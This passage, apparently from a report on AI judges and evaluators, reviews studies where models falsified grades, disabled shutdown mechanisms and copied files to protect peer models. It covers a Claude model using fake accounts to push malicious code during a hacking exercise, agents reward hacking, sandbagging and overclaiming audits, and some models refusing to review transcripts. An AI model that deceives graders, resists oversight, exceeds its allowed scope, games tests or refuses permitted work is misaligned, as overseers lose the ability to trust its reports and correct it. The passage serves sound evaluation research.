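All eight models protected peers in some way, but not all falsified grades. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's files to safety, and these behaviours had the highest rates. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs for a peer it had got on well with. That figure does not measure how often a judge would falsify a grade.

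The most direct evidence of intent is the models' written reasoning, which the team told them nobody would monitor. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct and noted that this would lift the peer above the threshold. If the reasoning reflects what produced the grades, these cases meet all three parts of the definition.

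Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused openly to take part, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the tester without a grade, but it is not collusion. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Rundong Yang, reports a similar split in a separate experiment on four models. Some overrode the shutdown decision strategically, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Protecting peers is therefore common but not universal among the models tested.

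### The effects of friendship and observation

Each judge had a memory file describing 47 rounds of games with the peer. Players in these games gain by trusting each other. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. Potter and colleagues found that models protected cooperative peers most but sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

The effect of the history could be imitation, though it looks like loyalty. The file for a cooperative peer recorded that the two agents had cooperated more than 90% of the time, so a false pass would continue that pattern. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that agents' apparent favouritism towards their own group came mainly from copying behaviour they had observed. With a scripted history in which the group treated everyone equally, favouritism fell to about zero. When the history showed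 the group favouring outsiders, all 15 models favoured outsiders too. A tester should therefore avoid showing a judge a record of other judges' generous grading, even as background.

Potter and colleagues also compared judges that expected monitoring with judges that did not. Those that expected it complied more often, which suggests that they knew what they were supposed to do. But according to the supplement to a later paper by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the judges that expected monitoring were also warned that the company would retrain or replace evaluators that graded inaccurately. They might have complied to protect themselves, or simply because their instructions stressed accuracy more. A cleaner test would tell both groups to grade accurately, threaten neither, and vary only whether a person would read the verdicts.

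The judge was responsible for shutting down the failing peer, and the supplement's main measure for this comparison is how much more often it failed to do so when unmonitored. This measure, too, is separate from the grade, because a judge can accurately report a failing score and still disobey by not pressing the shutdown button.

### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm

An obvious objection is that these scenarios are staged. Few real judges are given a file about their friendship with the model they are grading and then told that a low score will end its existence. The judge may recognise a familiar story and act it out. Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues list several possible causes, including role-play, patterns from training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. They do not claim to know which is right.

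Earlier experiments on self-preservation had a related weakness. Google DeepMind researchers found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team behind the peer experiments, told Kahn that the team's prompts contained no such language. That answers one criticism, but the friendship and the threat of shutdown are still unusually prominent in these experiments.

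Several variations in the later paper address staging more directly. The team replaced OpenBrain with the name of the model's real developer, replaced the trust games with ordinary conversation about topics such as weather and travel, and added instructions to grade strictly by the data. They also reproduced the file-copying behaviour in two tools that programmers use to run agents. A developer worried about its own judge could run these variations with its real grading instructions. If false grades appear only with the invented company and the trust games, role-play becomes a more likely explanation.

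An independent team has since repeated the original experiments on five of the models. It confirmed that judges favoured peers in their evaluations, and favoured cooperative peers more in most scenarios. The size of this bias was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Its developer may have changed the model, so a measurement of collusion can go out of date without the tester noticing.

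The replication also tested whether models were protecting a fellow AI or just avoiding harm. For four models, it kept the history of cooperation but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as strongly as the AI. A separate model could tell from their reports nearly every time whether the subject was a person, which shows that they had understood the change.

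This is good evidence against a special loyalty among AI models, but it can't rule out a modest one, because with about 50 runs per condition, a single comparison between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The replication measured how often models protected the subject but did not establish why they did.

The result is only partly reassuring. A judge that falsifies a grade out of general kindness is still colluding under the definition used here, because it knows the true verdict and misreports it for the target's sake. If the motive is kindness to anyone, a judge from another company may do the same. Hiding the consequences of the grade from the judge would then help more than hiding the target's family.

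The replication also found that larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. More reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so a tester can't assume that letting a judge reason for longer will make it more honest.

### Do judges protect their own family more than strangers?

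The original experiments can't distinguish leniency from collusion. By default, the judge and its peer shared a family name, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", so a judge that favored its own family would produce the same results as one that was lenient toward every model.

The later paper includes a way to test for family loyalty. Gemini and Claude judges worked with a peer whose name placed it in their own family, another company's closed family, the open Llama family or an invented one. The supplement describes the method but not the results, so it is not evidence that such loyalty exists.

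*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides the closest positive evidence. It examines how five models treated other models in seven settings, for example whether they supported a subordinate agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for their own families than for others. This makes a family motive more plausible for those two models, but supporting a related model is very different from falsifying its grade. Cassel and colleagues also stress that they measured only apparent regard, because behaviour alone does not establish its cause.

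*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) studied a family effect that doesn't involve models protecting each other. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, though that increase could be due to chance, and 6.9% when they were labelled as GPT models. Labels for two meaningless groups, Blue and Green, had at least as large an effect. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these differences.

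A judge affected in this way might pass a wrong answer from a model in its own family because the label made the answer more convincing. The grade would match the judge's actual assessment, so this would be bias, not collusion. None of these studies shows that a judge falsifies grades more often for its own family than for other models.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A tester can separate most of the explanations by changing the consequences of a failing grade, changing which model the target appears to be, and asking the judge a factual question about the same evidence. The replies must stay the same throughout. As in Anthropic's label test, they should come from a model outside the comparison, so that writing style doesn't reveal the author.

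In one useful version, the tester reverses the usual consequence by telling the judge that a chatbot that passes will be retired because the study is finished, while one that fails will stay in service for more research. A judge that grades to keep the chatbot running now has a reason to fail it, but one that only becomes lenient when the stakes seem high will still be lenient.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for replies that should fail, compared with a version in which the grade has no consequences.

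| Explanation | Failing means shutdown | Passing means shutdown | Target labelled as a stranger, not a relative | Separate factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | No change | No change | No change | Correct answer |
| Shared blind spot | No change | No change | No change | Wrong answer |
| Family preference without protection | No change | No change | Fewer false passes | Correct or wrong |
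| Leniency whenever stakes are high | More false passes | More false passes | No change | Correct or wrong |
| Reluctance to harm anyone | More false passes | No increase, perhaps a fall | No change | Correct answer |
| Protection of relatives | More false passes | No increase, perhaps a fall | Shutdown has less effect | Correct answer |

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test in *Context Over Content*. Three judges graded the same 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe, either with no stated consequence or with one added sentence about what the scores would lead to. On the two safety collections, the share flagged as unsafe fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points when the sentence said low scores would lead to retraining, 2.6 points when it said they would lead to permanent removal, and 3.0 points when it said high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

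A judge trying to protect the target should have been most lenient when warned that the target could be permanently removed, but that warning had the smallest average effect. The pattern was clearer in the largest single result, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful replies when the prompt mentioned no consequence, 30.8% under the threat of removal, 26.0% under the threat of retraining and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. This looks more like a general reaction to high stakes than an attempt to save the target, although a judge might also see release as good for the target.

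The effects were small and uneven. Of the 72 comparisons on safety material, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change. Gupta and colleagues counted the unchanged results as lenient. Some of the shift towards leniency was an improvement, because Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of clearly safe replies when no consequence was stated and 7.3% when one was.

A keyword search of 4,560 verdicts found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues call the behaviour "evaluation faking", but they did not test whether the judges knew the right verdicts. The search does show that someone reading a judge's reasoning can miss an influence on its grades.

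The factual question provides the missing evidence of what the judge knows. The library could show the judge the search log in a new conversation that doesn't mention grades, targets or consequences, and ask whether the log lists a printed copy on the shelf. It should repeat the question in different words, because a judge that changes its answer has no settled belief for its grade to contradict. The method works best when the rubric depends on a plain fact. "Is this reply harmful?" already asks for a judgement, so asking it separately reveals less about what the judge knows.

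Suppose the library takes 100 replies that break its rule and counts the judge's false passes:

| Consequence of the grade | Labelled as a relative | Labelled as another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Failing means shutdown | 30 | 14 |
| Passing means shutdown | 6 | 9 |

The threat of shutdown adds 20 false passes for a relative but only 4 for a stranger. The judge passes only 10 replies when nothing is at stake, so it is not generally lenient. False passes fall slightly when a pass would cause the shutdown, so the judge isn't just reacting to high stakes either. If it also answers the factual question correctly for 28 of the 30 replies it passed, it probably detected the violation in most of them. Together, these results would be strong evidence of collusion on behalf of relatives.

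The library would still need more than 100 replies. The family-specific effect is 16 points (20 − 4), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 30 if the verdicts are independent.

### Why finding no collusion is weak evidence

The experiments show that several leading models will sometimes falsify a grade in a staged test when an honest grade would lead to another model's shutdown. They don't show that a developer's judge does this in a real safety test, or that it does so out of loyalty to its family, though both are possible. But a tester who looks for collusion and finds none has only weak evidence that it is absent.

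A judge may behave honestly whenever it recognises that it is being tested. Potter and colleagues found that models complied more when they expected to be monitored, and a test for collusion is a form of monitoring. The factual question has the same weakness, because a judge that guesses the question's purpose can answer falsely and look mistaken instead of dishonest.

Even rare collusion could matter. Suppose the library will reject its chatbot if it fails more than 10 of 200 conversations, and it fails 11. The judge can get it accepted by falsifying one verdict. A reviewer who rereads 20 of the 190 passes at random has about one chance in ten of finding the false one, and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

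## Choosing and combining graders from other families

If a judge favours models from its own family, by accident or on purpose, the obvious remedy is to use a judge from another company. This removes one source of error but can add others. A tester can also combine several outside judges, but their errors usually overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent judges would.

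### What an outside judge corrects

A judge from another family can't favour its own answers because the test contains none. The target's wording is also less familiar to it, and it tends to share fewer of the target's mistakes. It will still share some, since errors also correlate between models from different companies.

In a comparison between companies, using a rival's judge may only reverse the bias. In the earlier example with two equally biased judges, family A's real lead over family B was 6 percentage points. Judge A's scores gave a lead of 10 points and judge B's a lead of 2, so switching from A to B changes the error from +4 to −4. A judge from a third family with no model in the comparison would be better, unless it had been trained on text from one of the models being compared.

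An outside judge may also be less capable. In an earlier example, a judge related to the library's chatbot missed about 7% of its 40 breaches and reported 37. An unbiased outside judge that misses 20% would report only 32, so switching to it would remove the bias but make the count less accurate. The library should choose between judges by how many known breaches each one misses.

### Asking another model to review the verdict

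Cost, contracts or data rules may prevent a tester from replacing the judge. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model could correct the first. The first model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. The second model, here called the reviewer (the paper's term is "auditor"), receives the question, reasoning and answer, and gives the final verdict. It gets no warning that the reasoning may be biased.

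The team used multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. They added a cue in favour of one option, such as a remark that most people had chosen it, experts recommended it or the user believed it. Other cues were irrelevant comments about the option. Qwen2.5-72B always answered first, and five models from other companies took turns as the reviewer. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

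| Reviewer | Majority's opinion | Experts' opinion | Irrelevant comment | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

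No reviewer was best for every cue. GPT-4o did best on three cues but did not help when the user had stated an opinion. In that case, GLM-5 raised accuracy by 23.5 points. In 13 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and cue, the final answers were less accurate than with no reviewer, though some of those differences were tiny.

A good judge was not necessarily a good reviewer either. Answering alone, Kimi was the most accurate of the study's nine models on three of the four cues, and it averaged 88.6%, but it had the lowest average as a reviewer. With the majority cue, Qwen alone was right on 83.0% of questions and Kimi alone on 87.5%, but when Kimi reviewed Qwen's answers, only 40.0% of the final answers were right. Kimi must therefore have changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 43% of the questions.

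A tester who could replace Qwen would have done better with Kimi alone than with any of these pairs. More generally, an outside model should give its own verdict from the original evidence before seeing another judge's reasoning. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where a second analysis agent made a misleading account worse.

Wang and colleagues also built a rule for picking a reviewer for each kind of cue. Half of a candidate's score comes from its accuracy when reviewing Qwen's answers to practice questions. The rest comes from its accuracy alone and from how differently it behaves from Qwen. On separate test questions, accuracy was 88.4% with this rule, 82.4% with GPT-4o reviewing every question, and 80.5% with no reviewer. The whole gain over GPT-4o came from sending questions with a user's opinion to GLM-5. Without the practice results, the rule selected Kimi every time and accuracy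 fell to 66.0%. A tester should therefore test the models as a pair, because their separate scores are a poor guide. To use the rule, a tester must also know in advance which cue a question contains, and often they won't.

The study provides less evidence that the reviewer should come from another family. No pair had Qwen2.5-72B review its own reasoning, so the study doesn't measure how much an outside reviewer gains over self-review. In the only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B reviewed a much smaller Qwen model. That pair averaged 80.7%, better than four of the five with outside reviewers, but the model being reviewed was different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

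Outside reviewers did better on a second set of tasks. In these, a user stated an opinion, and the models then had to pick which of two answers people preferred. Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 25.5% of the time. The outside reviewers raised this to between 45.0% and 53.0%, while the same-family pair reached 40.5%.

Models from different developers can behave alike. When Wang and colleagues compared the models' responses to five prompts, the GPT models were about as similar to the Qwen models as members of one family are to each other. Kimi differed most from the other models, yet it was the worst reviewer on average, and GPT-4o was the best.

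Each figure in the table comes from 200 questions, so gaps of a few points may be chance. GPT-4o's gain of 5.7 points on the majority cue could be chance, but its gain of 16.3 points on the expert cue is too large for that. The experiments tested only biases that came from remarks in the question, so they did not test whether a reviewer can correct a judge's favouritism towards models in its own family.

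### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel combines separate verdicts from several judges. Verga and colleagues proposed one in 2024, and Wang and colleagues list it among methods that pool the final answers of models from different families. Panels are now common, and several tests in earlier sections used them, including the Petri run on Claude Opus 4.8.

A panel of models can find many of the mistakes in a test. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to look for mistakes in published AI tests. Experts had independently identified 24 problems in one set of 50 biology tasks, and the panel's findings exactly matched 20 of them. Checking all 50 tasks cost less than $15. In another test, which had been through several rounds of expert review, the models helped to find 12 mistakes that its creators later confirmed.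 In one case, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another.

But Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 10 of those 12, so a panel could have added at most two. The list of 12 came from the models' own findings, so it excludes any mistake that all the models missed. How much a panel adds depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

Suppose *n* judges each give a score, and their errors are equally large and have an average correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that their errors rise and fall together exactly. If a single judge's error has variance σ², the error in the panel's average score has variance

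σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

With *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at *r* = 0.2 | Effective number at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 |

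The effective number of judges can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many are added. Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are therefore worth more than any number whose errors correlate at 0.6. By this formula, nine judges would be worth two votes, as in the title of Kohli's paper, if their errors correlated at about 0.44.

Pombal and colleagues reported agreement scores for judges from five families of 0.15 in programming and 0.31 on simple instructions, which give a rough idea of real values of *r*. If those scores are close to *r*, the five judges were equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges in programming and 2.2 on simple instructions.

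The formula covers only errors that vary from one reply to the next. If every judge scores every reply half a point too high, the panel's average is also half a point too high, and adding judges won't change that.

Correlation matters even more when the aim is to catch violations. If two judges each miss a share *p* of them, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two judges each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 4% of errors. If their misses correlate at 0.5, both will miss the same 12%, three times as many.

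A tester can estimate *r* from replies known to break the rule. If two judges each miss 20 of 100 breaches, and 12 of those are missed by both, then *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. Agreement on ordinary replies can mislead, because two judges may agree on thousands of harmless replies whether they miss the same breaches or different ones.

These counts can also help in choosing which judge to add. Suppose the library's present judge misses 20 of 100 known breaches. One candidate misses 15, including 14 that the present judge also misses. Another misses 30, but only 8 of those are ones the present judge misses too. If a flag from either judge is enough, adding the first candidate leaves 14 breaches unnoticed and adding the second leaves 8, so the second is the better addition even though it is the weaker judge, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

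### Majority vote or any flag

With three judges, the library can fail a reply if at least two judges fail it, or if any one does. Suppose 40 of its 200 conversations contain a breach, and each judge misses 20% of breaches and wrongly fails 5% of good replies. The right-hand columns assume that the judges share a single verdict on half of the conversations and decide independently on the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

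| Rule | Breaches missed, independent judges | False alarms, independent judges | Breaches missed, *r* = 0.5 | False alarms, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| At least two of three | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Any of three | 0.3 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 15.4 |

A majority vote halves the missed breaches and nearly eliminates false alarms if the judges are independent, but if they are correlated, it catches only about two more breaches than a single judge.

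The any-flag rule suits a search for dangerous behaviour, where a miss is worse than a wasted half-hour of reading. Its raw count overstates the violation rate because it includes too many false alarms. With independent judges, it would flag about 62 conversations when only 40 contain a breach. People have to read the flagged replies before the library publishes a figure. Tu and colleagues designed their system to be used this way, with experts deciding whether each finding is a real mistake.

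A majority vote can also do worse than the panel's best member. Suppose one judge misses 5% of breaches and the other two miss 40% each, all independently. The majority will miss about 18%, mainly because the two weak judges outvote the strong one whenever both miss a breach. So if a developer's own model is by far the best judge available, adding two weaker judges from other families and taking a majority vote could make the result fairer to other families but less accurate overall. The any-flag rule avoids the extra misses, since the weak judges can add flags but can't remove them. Another option is to give the best judge more weight.

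One outside judge may be enough if it catches nearly all known breaches, particularly if the other candidates also miss the ones it misses. A panel is more useful when no candidate is clearly the best or when the candidates have different weaknesses.

### What to do when judges disagree

Averaging the verdicts hides disagreement, and judges often disagree on the replies that most need a careful reading. The library should send split verdicts to a person who doesn't know how each judge voted, without letting the judges discuss the case first. Kimi's results as a reviewer show how badly another model's reasoning can mislead a judge, and Soffer and colleagues found that models sometimes adopt a wrong answer that their peers agree on.

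People should also read some of the conversations that every judge passed, because these include any failures that all the judges missed. In the correlated example, all three judges pass about 149 conversations, and about four of these contain a breach. A person who reads 30 of the 149 at random has about a 60% chance of finding at least one breach.

If a judge belongs to the target's family, its verdicts need separate treatment. With only one target, the tester can simply leave that judge out. But in a comparison of several companies' models, this gives each target a different panel. Suppose GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge one another, and no judge grades its own family. If the GPT judge is unusually strict, it will lower the scores of the Claude and Gemini models but not those of the GPT models. The regression described earlier can correct for strictness, but only if the tester keeps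 every judge's individual verdicts.

The alternative is to keep all three judges for every target. If each judge gives its own family the same bonus, the bonuses cancel out in the ranking. They still raise every model's pass rate, which matters if the models have to meet a fixed threshold.

### Who runs the test

An assessment can be independent in one respect but not in others, because the grading model, the people who run the test and the right to publish are separate matters. A developer can use a rival's model to grade its own and still choose the scenarios, decide which transcripts people read and keep a bad result private. Outsiders can run the test but use the developer's model to read the evidence, as METR did at OpenAI. Outsiders can also do all the work independently and then find that the developer controls what they may publish.

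In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor has no interest in flattering the model it tests, though it may have an interest in making the model look bad.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't have that problem because it is a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious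 code.

The institute published its findings in August 2026. In October, Anthropic published its own study of the same behaviour, alongside a separate report from the institute. XenoSpectrum reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. An improvement that depends on detecting a test may disappear in real use. Readers with only one organisation's report might have seen only one of these explanations.

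Preparing records for outside reviewers can expose gaps before their review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had found three such cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI agents it used for the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth case, while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found no other cases as serious. METR's involvement made the records more complete, but a model from the target's family still did most of the reading.

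### How much outsiders may see

An outside evaluator that sees only a company's finished report can check the argument but not whether the company left something out. That check is still worthwhile. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the staff survey behind the case for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

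Some evaluators have had much closer access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In another project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access lets them look at material that a company might not think to include in a report. But six people can't read millions of transcripts themselves, so they need models to help, and the access doesn't determine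 which models they use. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in the same article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Who may publish the result

METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after that announcement but under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that risk was low. The veto had no visible effect on this review, but if a company can veto reviews, readers can't know whether it has blocked others, so a collection of favourable reviews is weaker evidence than it looks.

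The new arrangement removes the veto. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

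Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories in the October announcement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

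A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because of commercial sensitivity but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Giving a second reader confidential access would be a sensible compromise, since that reader could check METR's reasoning without competitors getting the data.

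### Whether the outsiders are independent

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

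The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The evidence on social ties is mixed. METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests it doesn't merely approve what the company writes. But METR also agreed with the company in each of these reviews that the risk was low, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that reflects the evidence or a shared outlook. People who know one another and have similar training can share blind spots, just as related models can.

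Adding evaluators with different backgrounds would help for the same reason that a panel needs judges with different weaknesses. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's announcement *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

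## Checking the grader against known flaws and correcting its score

A grader from outside the model's family may miss as many breaches as one from inside it, so a tester has to measure what each one misses. The most direct way is to give the grader cases with known verdicts and count its mistakes. The tester can also use the results to correct the grader's overall score.

Suppose the library collects 100 replies that break its rule and 500 that follow it, and has the judge grade them all. The judge correctly fails 70 of the 100 bad replies, so its sensitivity is 70% and it misses 30% of breaches. It passes 490 of the 500 good replies, so its specificity is 98% and its false alarm rate is 2%.

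### Where known answers come from

| Source | How the tester knows the right verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts labelled by people | Someone read the transcript and recorded what happened | Labelling is slow, and nobody can label a fault that nobody has found |
| Planted flaws | The tester put the flaw there | It may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one |
| Tasks a program can check | An answer key or a program settles the question | Few safety questions can be settled this way |

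Human labels can also be biased towards the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it. Labellers should choose their label before they see the judge's verdict.

An answer key can be too crude to check a judge's assessment of reasoning. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and say whether it was sound. The key showed only whether the final answer was right. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, a judge that called the reasoning unsound would be marked wrong.

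Planted flaws are useful for checking whether an auditor read the material at all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) hid defects in files that agents had to review. In one security audit, an example selected for illustration, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, found none of the four defects, and overstated how much it had checked.

### METR's labelled transcripts

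METR (2025) built a collection called MALT to test the reliability of its monitors, which are models that read transcripts looking for misbehaviour. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The transcripts include 103 natural cases of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better score.

METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it created some by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hide its abilities. It then had Claude Sonnet 4 remove any mention of these instructions from the written reasoning.

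Each monitor scored transcripts from 0 to 10. Lowering the score at which a transcript counts as suspicious catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5% of innocent transcripts. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the reward-hacking figure at 98%, achieved by GPT-5. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor in 2025, so the improvement on METR's 87% may come from differences in the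 set-up rather than better models.

Because misbehaviour is usually rare, an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise more false flags than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 80% of them will flag those 80 and wrongly flag 495 others, so about six in seven flags will be false. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not practical where it's very important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

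Hall and Thompson also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to review the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A developer planning to use one of these models as an auditor should therefore check that it will review transcripts under the real instructions, and count any refusal as a missing verdict, not as a pass.

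Hall and Thompson left for later the question of whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company. MALT's sandbagging transcripts could not settle it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all of them. Only the Claude auditors are from the same family, so a difference between them and the GPT auditors could be due to family or ability. Claude monitors did rather poorly in METR's original test. METR suspects that its prompt did not suit them, though the result might look like leniency towards a relative. Telling monitors which model they were reading when they looked for sandbagging made no difference to their performance.

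The detection rates may overstate how often monitors catch natural misbehaviour. METR found its reward-hacking cases partly by searching for keywords and odd scores, so well-hidden cases are probably underrepresented. Monitors also miss obvious misbehaviour. In one run, an agent altered the clock so that its program would seem to run 1,000 times faster than it did, and the monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0.

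### Finding flaws planted in a model

Labelled transcripts test whether a grader can recognise misbehaviour. An auditor must also elicit it, and testing that ability requires a model with a known flaw.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tests whether a language model can find flaws planted in other models. The researchers fixed their plan and judging rules before training any models. They then reversed the effect of one characteristic, such as age or drowsiness, in each of eight models that predict whether a patient will die or become dependent on care. The language model, which could only query these models, found seven of the flaws in all three of its runs and missed the eighth every time. The missed flaw changed the affected predictions least, though an ordinary audit script found it.

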